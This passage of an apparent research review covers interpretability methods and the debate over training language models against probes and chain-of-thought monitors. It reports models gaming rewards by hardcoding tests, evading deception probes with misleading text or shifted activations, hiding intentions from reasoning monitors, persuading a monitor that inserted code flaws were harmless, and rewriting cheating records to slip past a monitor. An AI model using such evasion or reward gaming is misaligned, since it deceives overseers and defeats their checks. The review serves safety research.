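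Over 100 steps, the average probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the share of correct answers fell from 57 to 32 percent. The probe read a separate copy of the model, which the students reloaded from the latest version each round, so no gradient passed through it. In a second run from an earlier version of the model, every answer ended up using stock phrases such as "step by step" and "this works". These phrases had been more common in correct solutions when the students trained the probe, but now they also appeared with wrong arithmetic.

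Multiplying the probe's score by the result of an exact check prevented the failure. A wrong answer could then earn at most 0.1, however high the probe scored it. This is safe because the exact check already identifies the right answers, so it would not help with tasks without one. The project covers one game, and the students tried the probe as a reward only on the small model.

The contrast with Goodfire's result suggests that blocking gradients through the probe is not enough by itself. Goodfire also used a much larger model, probes trained on many failed corrections, and separate judges of the text. No experiment has shown which of these differences mattered most.

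The way a probe combines scores from different tokens also affects whether it keeps working during training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that probes averaging over a response or using only its last token stopped working as responses grew longer during training. A probe that learned which tokens to focus on was much less sensitive to length.

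### Steering vectors during training

A steering vector can also guide training without serving as a score. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, added vectors to a model's activations while it learned from reference answers, then removed them for testing. For each prompt, they calculated

δ = (mean activation on the reference answer) − (mean activation on the model's own answer)

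They calculated these vectors once, before training. In the most successful version, they rotated each activation a tenth of the way toward δ, keeping its length fixed. The optimizer adjusted only the model's weights to make the reference answer more likely, so it had no probe score to exploit.

On the GSM8K math problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 64.1 percent accuracy with the rotation method, compared with 59.1 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the vectors without keeping the length fixed gave 62.9 percent, while adding random vectors at the same setting lowered accuracy to 54.8 percent, so the direction mattered. Across three Qwen models and four datasets, the rotation method beat ordinary fine-tuning in 11 of 12 comparisons. On a Llama model the average gain was only 0.23 points, apparently because the best layer for the vector was different.

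Adding the vector again at test time removed the benefit, even though the model had been trained with it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the vector supplies the style and format of the reference answers during training, so the weights can learn the rest. In support of this, training changed the activations in a direction almost at right angles to the vector.

They also used a direction in reinforcement learning, where it does act as a score. The basic algorithm samples eight answers to a question and compares each reward with the group's average. If all eight are wrong, every reward is the same and the model learns nothing from that question. Chen and colleagues used the mean difference between right and wrong answers as a "correctness" direction. For wrong answers only, they then added a small term to the training signal A:

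A = A_check + 0.1·z

Here A_check comes from the automatic check, and z measures how far the answer's activations point along the correctness direction compared with the rest of the group.

This design limits the damage a misleading direction can do. If at least one of the eight answers is right, the check gives each wrong answer a signal of about −0.35 or lower. With eight answers, z can't exceed about 2.6, so the added term is at most 0.26 and the total stays negative. Training can therefore directly reinforce a wrong answer only when all eight are wrong.

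The added term raised accuracy by 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points on two sets of math problems across three models. On programming problems, one model improved, one got worse and one did not change. Chen and colleagues suggest that code needs a different correctness direction. They repeated several fine-tuning experiments with three random seeds and still found gains on math. The reinforcement learning results come from single runs, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

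## What the cases share and which constraints worked

The eight kinds of search differ mainly in what the optimizer can change, from the pixels of an image to the weights of a language model. For each kind, the table gives a typical degenerate solution and one constraint that researchers tried.

| Search | Score | Free to vary | Degenerate solution | Constraint | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
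| Images | A neuron's activation | Pixels | Fine-grained noise | Natural frequency magnitudes (MACO) | More natural images in the first tests, weak class recognition in a later one | Lower activation |
| Text | Activation of a neuron, latent or direction | Tokens | Gibberish | Fluency penalty | More readable prompts, but no clearer for SAE latents | Lower activation |
| Truth probes | Consistency and confidence | Probe weights | A probe for an unrelated property | Confidence term | Blocks constant answers but not other properties | Favors the largest contrast in the data |
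| SAE strengths | Reconstruction error plus L1 penalty | Encoder and dictionary | Activations that are too weak | Fixed number of active latents (TopK) | No systematic shrinkage | Someone must choose L0 |
| SAE features | Reconstruction error at a given L0 | Encoder and dictionary | Latents that mix features | Nested groups (Matryoshka) | Less absorption, conflicting results on recovery | More hedging |
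| Subspaces (DAS) | Swaps with the predicted output | A rotation | A direction that activates a silent pathway | Penalty on unnatural activity in later layers | Wrong-pathway share of successes fell from nearly all to under 5% in GPT-2 | About 5 to 11 points of success rate |
| Steering vectors | Probability of a target text | Direction and length | A vector so strong that it damages the output | Fixed activation norm | Little difference at usable strengths | Weakens the rest of the activation |
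| Models trained on a probe | The probe's score | Model weights | Shifted activations with unchanged behavior | No gradient through the probe | Real improvement in one experiment, misleading text in another | A separate copy of the model to run |

Every constraint in the table left a problem unsolved or created a new one. How a constraint fails depends largely on how it acts on the search. It can remove bad solutions from the allowed set, allow them but penalize them, or change only which solution the optimizer reaches first, leaving the allowed set and the scores the same.

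### Constraints that remove solutions

If a constraint rules out a degenerate solution, optimization can't reach it however long it runs. The clearest success is fixing the length of an SAE's dictionary vectors at 1. This prevents the SAE from reducing its sparsity penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening the vectors to compensate, and it excludes no useful solutions.

Most other constraints also exclude some good solutions. Fel and colleagues point out that an image may have to depart from the frequencies of natural images to reveal what a network responds to, especially if the network relies on something spurious. When *Feature Accentuation* fixed the Fourier magnitudes to those of its starting photograph, the images came out slightly noisier and lower in contrast, and the paper suggests that the search was over-constrained. Restricting alignment maps to linear ones has a similar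 drawback, since it misses variables that the network encodes nonlinearly.

Banning one specific shortcut may only lead the search to the closest one still allowed. Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that made a model predict "dog" as the next word, and banned prompts containing "dog". The search found prompts that began with "canine".

A hard limit can even create a wrong optimum, as an L0 that is too low does when it favors mixed latents.

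### Constraints that put a price on solutions

A penalty replaces the score s with s − λR, where R measures how unnatural a solution is. Suppose a bad solution has score s_b and penalty R_b, and a good one has s_g and R_g. If the bad one scores higher and is also less natural, the good one wins only when

λ > (s_b − s_g)/(R_b − R_g)

The right-hand side varies between targets, so no single λ suits every neuron. It also depends on the units of the score. Thompson and colleagues warn that their settings suit targets on about the same scale as cross-entropy.

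If the bad solution scores higher and is at least as natural by the chosen measure, no value of λ helps. This explains why distance checks at the patched activation failed in Liu and Chen's gender task, where the misleading patches were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives a geometric reason why such patches can look ordinary. If Δ is the difference between the source and base activations, patching along a direction d of length 1 changes the activation by (d·Δ)d, which is never longer than Δ. With Δ = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0), the patch moves the activation by 3, while replacing the whole activation with the natural source activation moves it by 5. A patch can therefore activate a silent pathway without making an unusually large change. The penalty that worked in GPT-2 measured activity in later layers, where the pathway's effects appear.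 It worked only when the genuine signal was still available to the search.

Fluency penalties helped when the problem was gibberish. For random directions in Pythia-12B, Thompson and colleagues found that they could get prompts about as predictable as ordinary text by accepting alignment three standard deviations below the best, with the standard deviation calculated across random prompts. The penalty did not help for SAE latents, where searches tended to stop at values that were too low.

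A penalty on the wrong quantity can cause the failure itself, as the L1 penalty does when it shrinks an SAE's activations.

A hard limit and a penalty on the same quantity also fail to prevent the same problems. In the two-axis example, limiting the length to 10 gave the point (1.96, 9.81). Subtracting λ‖x‖² from the score instead gives x = w/(2λ), which is (2, 10) for λ = 0.25. Both points lie in the same direction, about a hundred standard deviations out on the quiet axis. Replacing length with Mahalanobis distance fixed the direction.

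### Choices that change what the search reaches first

An invertible change of coordinates can help a great deal, even though it leaves every possible solution and its score unchanged. Fourier coordinates helped in this way with older image networks. Changing the starting point also leaves the solutions and scores unchanged, but in prompt searches for SAE latents it mattered more than the fluency penalty.

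These choices take little compute and rule out no solutions, so they suit searches that get stuck at low scores. They are less reliable when unnatural solutions score higher, because the search can still reach them. Fel and colleagues tested the Fourier method on a vision transformer. When they kept its coordinates but removed its random transformations, the average logit rose from 3.2 to 12.4 and the images looked less like photographs.

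A parameterization can also remove solutions if it cannot express them, as a generator network does for images.

### Which failures are cases of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimization causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four variants.

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy value also selects for high noise. If the goal and the noise are independent and each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, a candidate with a proxy value of 4 has an expected goal value of only 2. Raj's search for steering strengths probably shows this effect, since most of the settings that seemed to meet the strictest limit on side effects did not meet it on new questions.

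In the extremal variant, optimization pushes the proxy into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The proxy may be a simplification that is accurate only near the original data, like gradient estimates of token swaps. The system itself may also behave differently past some boundary. Silent pathways fit this description almost exactly. Noisy images and overly strong steering vectors are also examples of the extremal variant.

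In the causal variant, an intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. In one form, metric manipulation, someone sets the proxy directly, like a teacher who changes grades without teaching. Training a language model through a fixed probe can do this by shifting the activations, and training an SAE can do it by rescaling the dictionary.

The adversarial variant requires an agent with different goals, such as a company that alters its network to make a regulator's visualizations misleading. The searches in the table can find degenerate solutions without such an agent.

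Truth probes trained without labels fit none of these well. The theorems of Farquhar and colleagues show that, across all possible probes, the loss is unrelated to whether a probe tracks truth, so optimization has no relationship to destroy. When linear probes do track truth in practice, the data and the training method are responsible. The unrestricted alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues studied are a similar case.

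Feature hedging is harder to classify because it involves no noise, unfamiliar data or outside intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe the regressional variant more loosely, as selecting for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Hedging fits that description, but so does almost any failure of a proxy. The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that including the regressional variant makes the definition of Goodhart's law very broad.

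### Many explanations of the same network

Ties like those between truth probes also occur in research on how networks compute their answers. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list its possible explanations.

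They first ran every subnetwork on its own and found 85 that performed the task perfectly. For each one, they looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per subnetwork, about 45,500 in total.

They also searched in the other direction, from an algorithm to the neurons that carry it out. They tried only two algorithms, although they counted 56 formulas that compute XOR. They still found 159 ways to match an algorithm's steps to neurons with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

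The hundreds of interpretations of a single subnetwork are the clearest evidence that natural data do not make an answer unique. They all fit the same activations on the task's ordinary inputs, and the researchers did not swap or optimize any activations to find them. More data would hardly have helped, because XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a small amount of noise.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with subnetworks, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2 percent of networks had exactly one match between algorithm and neurons, and none had exactly one interpreted subnetwork. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid subnetworks.

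Explanations that differ by even one neuron count as different here, so many of them may be close variants. But preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues note that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. It matters more to someone who wants to know which computation the network performs.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested whether different groups of neurons in a pretrained language model can have the same effect on its answers. One prompt asked for the villain in the story of the main character of *The Lion King*. Replacing the activations of 12 neurons with their activations on a simpler question about the main character changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons on this and similar questions. Among the questions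 where the full group changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

This is weaker evidence of conflicting explanations, because a network may contain redundant parts that all contribute. It does show that an intervention on one group of neurons can succeed even when other groups also matter.

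When several answers score equally well, a limit, a penalty or a change of coordinates justifies choosing one only if it reflects a real difference between them. New information is often more useful. Adding conversations with rivals separated two meanings of Jayabahu's truth labels, and an exact check of the arithmetic stopped a model from earning reward with stock phrases. In Méloux and colleagues' networks, the number of explanations fell as a network had to compute more logic gates at once, up to four.

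### Checks that exposed degenerate solutions

Running a method on a network with random weights shows how much of its score doesn't depend on what a network has learned. This test gave the strongest evidence against flexible alignment maps, which scored perfectly on language models that could not do the task. It was less decisive for SAEs. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that in small models, latents from random networks scored lower than latents from trained ones, but the gap narrowed in larger models. A random network may also preserve real structure from its input text, and an SAE could describe that structure correctly.

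In the same comparison, the variety of tokens a latent responded to was a more informative measure. Latents in later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while latents in random models stayed tied to one token or a few. Interpretability scores did not reflect this difference.

Testing on artificial data with known features is the only check here that compares an SAE's dictionary directly with the correct answer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used it to find mixed latents, and Korznikov and colleagues used it to find missing features. But the results also depend on the chosen L0 and on how recovery is measured, which may explain the conflicting rankings of Matryoshka SAEs.

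Held-out examples catch memorization, but many degenerate solutions work just as well on new examples, as the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP did. Exposing that direction required a different measurement, such as replacing the whole MLP activation. Makelov and colleagues recommend removing the disconnected part of a direction, and also comparing how much natural examples vary along that part and along the rest. The direction is suspect if the examples vary mostly along the disconnected part.

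Yavuz gives another example of a solution that passed the usual checks. On questions about capital cities, setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effect held on new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model needed the neurons, but there was no evidence that they held information about any particular city.

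Planted decoys test whether an optimizer will take an available shortcut. In tests of truth probes, the decoys were random words, and clustering methods with no consistency rule also tracked them. For images, Geirhos and colleagues added filters to one layer of a ResNet-50 that did not activate on natural images. All 512 visualizations in the layer became nearly identical, while accuracy did not change. The method works because optimized images produce much higher activations than photographs, so a threshold can separate the two. Liu and Chen's planted units in language models use the same kind of threshold.

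Because the researcher knows where the decoy is, this method can also measure how well a detector works, but only for the kinds of decoy tested. For example, Liu and Chen's threshold for suspicious patches worked well for visible pathways but missed almost all successes that used in-range pathways.

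## The argument over training on interpretability signals

Researchers disagree about whether to train language models on interpretability signals. Critics worry that such training makes the interpretability tool useless for checking the model. Supporters hope the training can teach things that are hard to teach by grading answers alone.

### The case against

Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the objection in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. He argued that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favors more aligned thoughts and partly favors unaligned ones that are harder to detect. He concluded: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He didn't say how large each effect is, and much of the later debate is about their relative size.

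In 2025, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz turned the objection into a rule and called training on interpretability signals "The Most Forbidden Technique". *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a survey of the debate, quotes the rule. Suppose a model produces an output X by a method M, and researchers have a technique T for analyzing M. Mowshowitz's rule is to train only on X, never on M or T, because T is how people detect misbehavior. For language models, this rules out grading the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, during training.

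According to the same survey, John Wentworth objects even to training on outputs, since human approval also rewards bad behavior that looks good.

### The case for studying it

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that all alignment training optimizes some proxy for good behavior. Developers accept proxies based on outputs, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to forbid ones based on internals. Internals might also show things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was in training.

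Bronson Schoen replied that the priority is to keep a detector that training has not touched. If developers train on outputs, they can still check the chain of thought and the internals. If they train on internals and the signs of bad behavior disappear, training may only have hidden them, and developers have no deeper level to check. Schoen also expects AI companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has shown that it causes hiding, which wrongly puts the burden of proof on the method's critics.

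Nanda answered that there is more than one way to use internals, so if linear probes stop working, nonlinear ones or probes for other concepts may still work. Nanda also doubted that there is much to lose yet, since researchers have not shown that using internals is important for anything beyond helping to detect misuse.

### Goodfire's intentional design

Thomas McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, proposes a more ambitious approach, "intentional design", in the company's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). Developers would inspect what each training example is about to teach a model and choose which parts it learns.

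McGrath's example is a text that solves math problems in pirate speech. An SAE can divide the update from this text among its latents:

aᵢ = average over tokens of fᵢ·(dᵢ·g)

Here fᵢ is the strength of latent i at a token, dᵢ is its dictionary vector, and g is the gradient with respect to the activation at that token. Some of the affected latents concern math, others concern pirate speech, and a few concern incidental habits, such as starting sentences with "So".

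A developer might want a model to learn the math in its training text but not the pirate speech. Removing the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because training on the text still rewards pirate speech and the model learns to represent it another way. McGrath calls this fighting gradient descent. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid the problem, and it lists gradient routing, which confines selected updates to specific parts of a network, as one of its influences.

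A reply in the forum thread *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) objects that the method works only if developers can correctly interpret every component, because otherwise the optimization pressure moves into the parts they don't understand.

Goodfire itself urged caution in March 2026, acknowledging in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Don't Fight Backprop* that its techniques were immature and probably unsuitable for the most advanced models. By July, it had announced a private test version of a training platform called Silico, according to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review of the evidence by a researcher at the safety group Aether.

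### Whether gradients pass through the probe

Most participants agree that passing gradients through a probe is the riskiest option because, as in the toxicity example, the activations can shift while the behavior stays the same. williawa's forum post *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) adds that a model probably represents a concept such as cheating in many places, while a linear probe reads only one direction.

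williawa argues that using the probe's score only as a reward should be safer, because reinforcement learning selects among answers the model already gives. Suppose half of the model's answers cheat, and the probe catches 99 percent of the cheating without flagging any honest answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the probe leaves 505 unflagged, of which 500 are honest and 5 are cheats. Only about 1 percent of the unflagged answers are cheats, so training at first rewards honest answers almost exclusively.

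The argument is convincing for the start of training, but the result can change later. Suppose honest answers and caught cheats start out equally common, with one missed cheat for every hundred honest answers. Honest answers earn an average reward of 0.5, because they solve the task half the time, while missed cheats earn 1 and caught cheats earn 0. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, each type's relative frequency grows as e^(reward × time). By time 9.2, honest answers outnumber caught cheats by about 100 to 1, but missed cheats are about as common as honest answers. If honest answers also earned 1, there would still be only one missed cheat for every hundred of them. The danger therefore depends on how hard it is to earn the reward honestly, as well as on the probe.

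The most detailed evidence comes from Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. They trained four models on programming tasks in which a model could cheat by hardcoding the answer to a visible test, and used deception probes to penalize cheating. The Aether review describes two ways the models evaded the probes. Some wrote text that misled the probes, for example by presenting the hardcoding as a wise engineering decision. In other cases, the models' activations changed so that the probes no longer detected cheating.

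The activations changed even without a probe penalty, and adding one did not make the change larger. A new probe trained on the programming task still detected hardcoding perfectly. When the probe penalty and the penalty on departing from the original model were both strong enough, training produced honest models that solved as many tasks as models with no incentive to cheat.

Other results suggest that whether a model learns to evade a probe depends on what other strategies can earn reward. In an experiment by Gupta and Jenner that the review discusses, the model could earn its reward only by writing harmful text that the probe missed, so no honest strategy could succeed. About 30 percent of the evasion remained when the original and trained models read identical text, so that part came from changed activations, even though training had not passed gradients through the probe.

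The detector's quality also matters. The survey describes a study of lie detectors in which models trained by reinforcement learning lied more than 85 percent of the time when the detector caught less than about 70 percent of lies. The rate of lying fell below 25 percent when the detector caught more than about 80 percent of lies, when training strongly penalized departing from an honest starting model, or when the models were trained on fixed pairs of answers.

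These studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of gradients. A direct comparison would train one model with gradients through a probe and another with the same probe as a reward, until both cheated equally rarely according to an exact check. Researchers could then measure how well new probes worked on each model. Repeating this on tasks that are progressively harder to complete honestly would show whether the reward method also fails when cheating earns much more reward than honest attempts.

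### Whether the probe is frozen or retrained

Nanda worries more about probes that developers retrain regularly, for example every 100 steps, than about frozen probes, which developers can probably replace with new ones after training. If the probe is continually updated as the representation changes, the model can evade it lastingly only by making the property hard for any probe to read. Nanda concedes that retraining probably also makes the method more effective.

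The evidence so far doesn't confirm the fear. In the honesty experiment with continually refitted probes, behavior improved and newly trained probes still worked almost as well as before. Taufeeque and colleagues found that periodic retraining made little difference to how honest their models became or how the models evaded the probes. But lasting damage might appear only after much longer training.

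To test this, researchers could train some models with frozen probes and others with retrained probes, many times longer than usual, and record how many labeled examples a new probe needs to reach a fixed accuracy. If that number grew only in the models trained with retrained probes, Nanda would be right. The test should also include nonlinear probes, since a property that linear probes can't detect may still be present in another form.

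### How much the tool covers

If a tool misses part of the relevant computation, a model can hide computation in that part. The clearest experiments on this use written reasoning. In an Anthropic study that the survey summarizes, researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws into code without alerting a monitor. When the monitor saw only the code, the model used its reasoning to design subtler flaws. When the monitor also saw the reasoning, the model learned to persuade it that the flaws were harmless. When the model had to evade both kinds of monitor at once, it could not use its reasoning to do better without alerting the one that saw it.

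Incomplete coverage may also explain part of the best-known negative result. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) trained a model against a monitor of its chain of thought. A little of this training made the model more capable and better behaved, but too much made it hide its intentions while it kept cheating. Josh Levy pointed out, in a comment that the survey cites, that the monitor could not see the model's actions. The model therefore only had to stop mentioning its plan. If the monitor had also seen the code, hiding the cheating might have been harder than solving the task honestly.

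Tools for reading activations have gaps too, as the tests of SAEs showed. Researchers could use Goodfire's pirate example to measure how much these gaps matter. They could hide some of the pirate latents from the algorithm, apply it as usual, and check whether the model learned pirate speech through the hidden latents. If hiding a few latents made the method useless, the objection about unknown components would be very strong.

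### Whether separate tools are held back for auditing

The two sides come closest to agreeing on Goodfire's suggestion to use one set of interpretability tools in training and another in testing. Training needs tools that use little compute, such as SAEs, while a final audit can use slower ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length. McGrath admits that both sets may share assumptions about how networks store information, which would make them less independent.

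Matt MacDermott gives an argument for keeping a detector out of training, which the survey also summarizes. Suppose only 10 percent of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones. If the developer tries ideas one at a time and discards every model that fails, aligned models that pass make up 9 percent of all models trained (0.1 × 0.9) and misaligned models that pass make up another 9 percent (0.9 × 0.1), so half of the accepted models are aligned. If the developer instead penalizes failure during training, and models can easily learn to pass without becoming aligned, passing no longer distinguishes aligned models from misaligned ones, and the aligned share of accepted models stays near 10 percent.

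The first approach is expensive because only 18 percent of models pass, so the developer would have to train between five and six on average to get one that does. The argument also assumes that models can easily learn to fool the test, which supporters of probe rewards dispute.

The forum post *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* recommends training on interpretability signals only once, after all other training, and running every evaluation on the version of the model from before that step. Alternating the two kinds of training would let new bad behavior develop repeatedly, and only the hidden kinds would survive each round.

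Nobody knows how independent the available detectors are. The Aether review points out that two detectors can be related because they miss the same misbehavior, or because training against one also damages the other. Researchers could measure this by training a separate copy of a model against each detector and testing every other detector on it. A detector that stayed accurate on all the copies trained against other detectors would be worth reserving for audits.

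### Whether the aim is capability or safety

Training on a probe that rewards clearer code creates little incentive for a model to disguise deception, while training on a deception probe creates a direct one. Training for capability might therefore do less damage to safety tools. But commercial demand would also be greatest for capability training, and Schoen's worry about adoption without evidence fully applies to it.

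The division between capability and safety may matter less than whether the rewards conflict. Kaufmann and others at Google DeepMind, whose abstract the survey quotes, separate the reward for a model's final output from the reward for its chain of thought. If cheating is the easiest way to pass a test, a reward for passing conflicts with a penalty for reasoning about cheating. They predicted that only conflicting rewards would make the reasoning harder to monitor, and their experiments confirmed that conflicting rewards do.

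The same design would work for activations. Researchers could train three copies of a model, one with a capability probe, one with a deception probe that conflicts with the task reward, and one with a deception probe that doesn't. They could then test all three copies with deception detectors they had kept out of training. If the two copies trained with deception probes gave very different results, whether a probe conflicts with the task reward would matter more than what it is meant to detect.

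*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favors training against sloppy work and cheating, but says developers should probably not deploy a model they catch plotting against them. Removing the visible signs of a plot would be much more dangerous than removing the signs of careless work.

### Byrnes's condition

Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about straightforward training of language models, but describes a design, inspired by human compassion, that avoids the most obvious failure. People feel bad when they believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system apparently responds to activity inside a learned model of the world. Yet this doesn't normally teach people to stop believing that the friend is suffering.

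Byrnes's explanation is that the brain updates beliefs and desires separately. In a simplified version, a list of numbers b represents what a person believes about a plan, and the plan's appeal is

V = w·b

Errors in prediction change how the brain computes b, while rewards change only the weights w. An interpretability tool that reads b can therefore influence the reward without the reward directly changing b to mislead the tool. This requires that the reward not update the part of the system that the tool reads.

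Byrnes later added a footnote that weakens the claim. Suppose a system already has two deceptive plans, and only one triggers the alarm. If it happens to try the other, the reward will make it more likely to do so again. The reward could therefore strengthen such a plan if it arose by chance, or gradually reinforce something close to it, though it would not directly create the plan.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on a language model does not meet the condition, because the reward updates the same weights that compute the activations. The frozen copy that Prasad and colleagues used meets it in a narrow sense, but the probe would miss an intention that leaves no trace in the text.

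Developers could get closer by freezing every layer up to the one the probe reads and training only the later layers. The activations at the probe's layer would then stay the same for any given text, and the probe would still read the model in use. But training could still produce deceptive computation in the later layers, which the probe doesn't read. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests using gradient routing so that the reward updates only the weights responsible for desires, but admits that nobody knows whether language models have such weights. Williawa also ranks separating beliefs from values as the safest design, but expects it to be very hard to achieve with language models.

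Even a perfect separation would not stop a model from writing misleading text. Some of the text that evaded the probes in Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments also scored low when the original, untrained model processed it. A useful experiment would train one model with its lower layers frozen and another with all layers free, using the same probe as a reward. If both models still cheated equally often, misleading text would be the main problem, and Byrnes's condition would offer little protection.

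### What AI laboratories have said

OpenAI's public position concerns written reasoning. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", giving up some improvement by not putting strong pressure on the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests of how well monitors can use this text and how reinforcement learning affects it. A related paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, lists accidental or indirect pressure among the reasons monitoring may become less effective. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call such monitoring an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy.

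In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that it does not train against monitoring of activations or chains of thought, with two exceptions. First, filters with access to earlier models' reasoning had selected some of the training examples. Second, a technical error had given the code that assigns rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes. Anthropic did not know how much this error had changed the model's reasoning. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

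The company does change its training in response to what its monitors find. To limit the damage, it uses three separate sets of data. Monitoring and audits form a "test set" that it does not train or tune against. When they reveal a problem, staff build a simple evaluation that reproduces the problem and use it to compare fixes. The data for the fix come from a third source.

Anthropic also tested its training monitor against optimization by asking Mythos Preview to rewrite records of cheating so that the monitor would be less likely to notice. After one attempt, the monitor still detected every case often enough to raise a serious alarm. When Mythos Preview could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning, detection fell below that level in about 40 percent of the cases. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically harsh because it does not train against the monitor, so its confidence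 in the monitor depends on keeping to that policy.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) counts three incidents, the earliest involving Claude Opus 4. It argues that checking 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the latest one. If 8 percent of episodes were affected, the chance of missing all of them was 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. An earlier error affected fewer than 0.01 percent of episodes, so the same check would have had at most a 1 percent chance of finding it. Redwood also notes that Anthropic's safety case did not depend heavily on reading the model's reasoning.

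OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally graded chains of thought too, and concluded that this probably had not substantially affected monitoring. Redwood's reviewer wrote in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The problem came up again in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

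Avoiding such errors may not be enough to protect a model's reasoning. In an appendix to Redwood's article, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, mostly because they do not sharply separate their reasoning from their answers, so training on the answers also changes the reasoning. If he is right, a developer could follow Mowshowitz's rule by training only on outputs and still make the chain of thought less informative.
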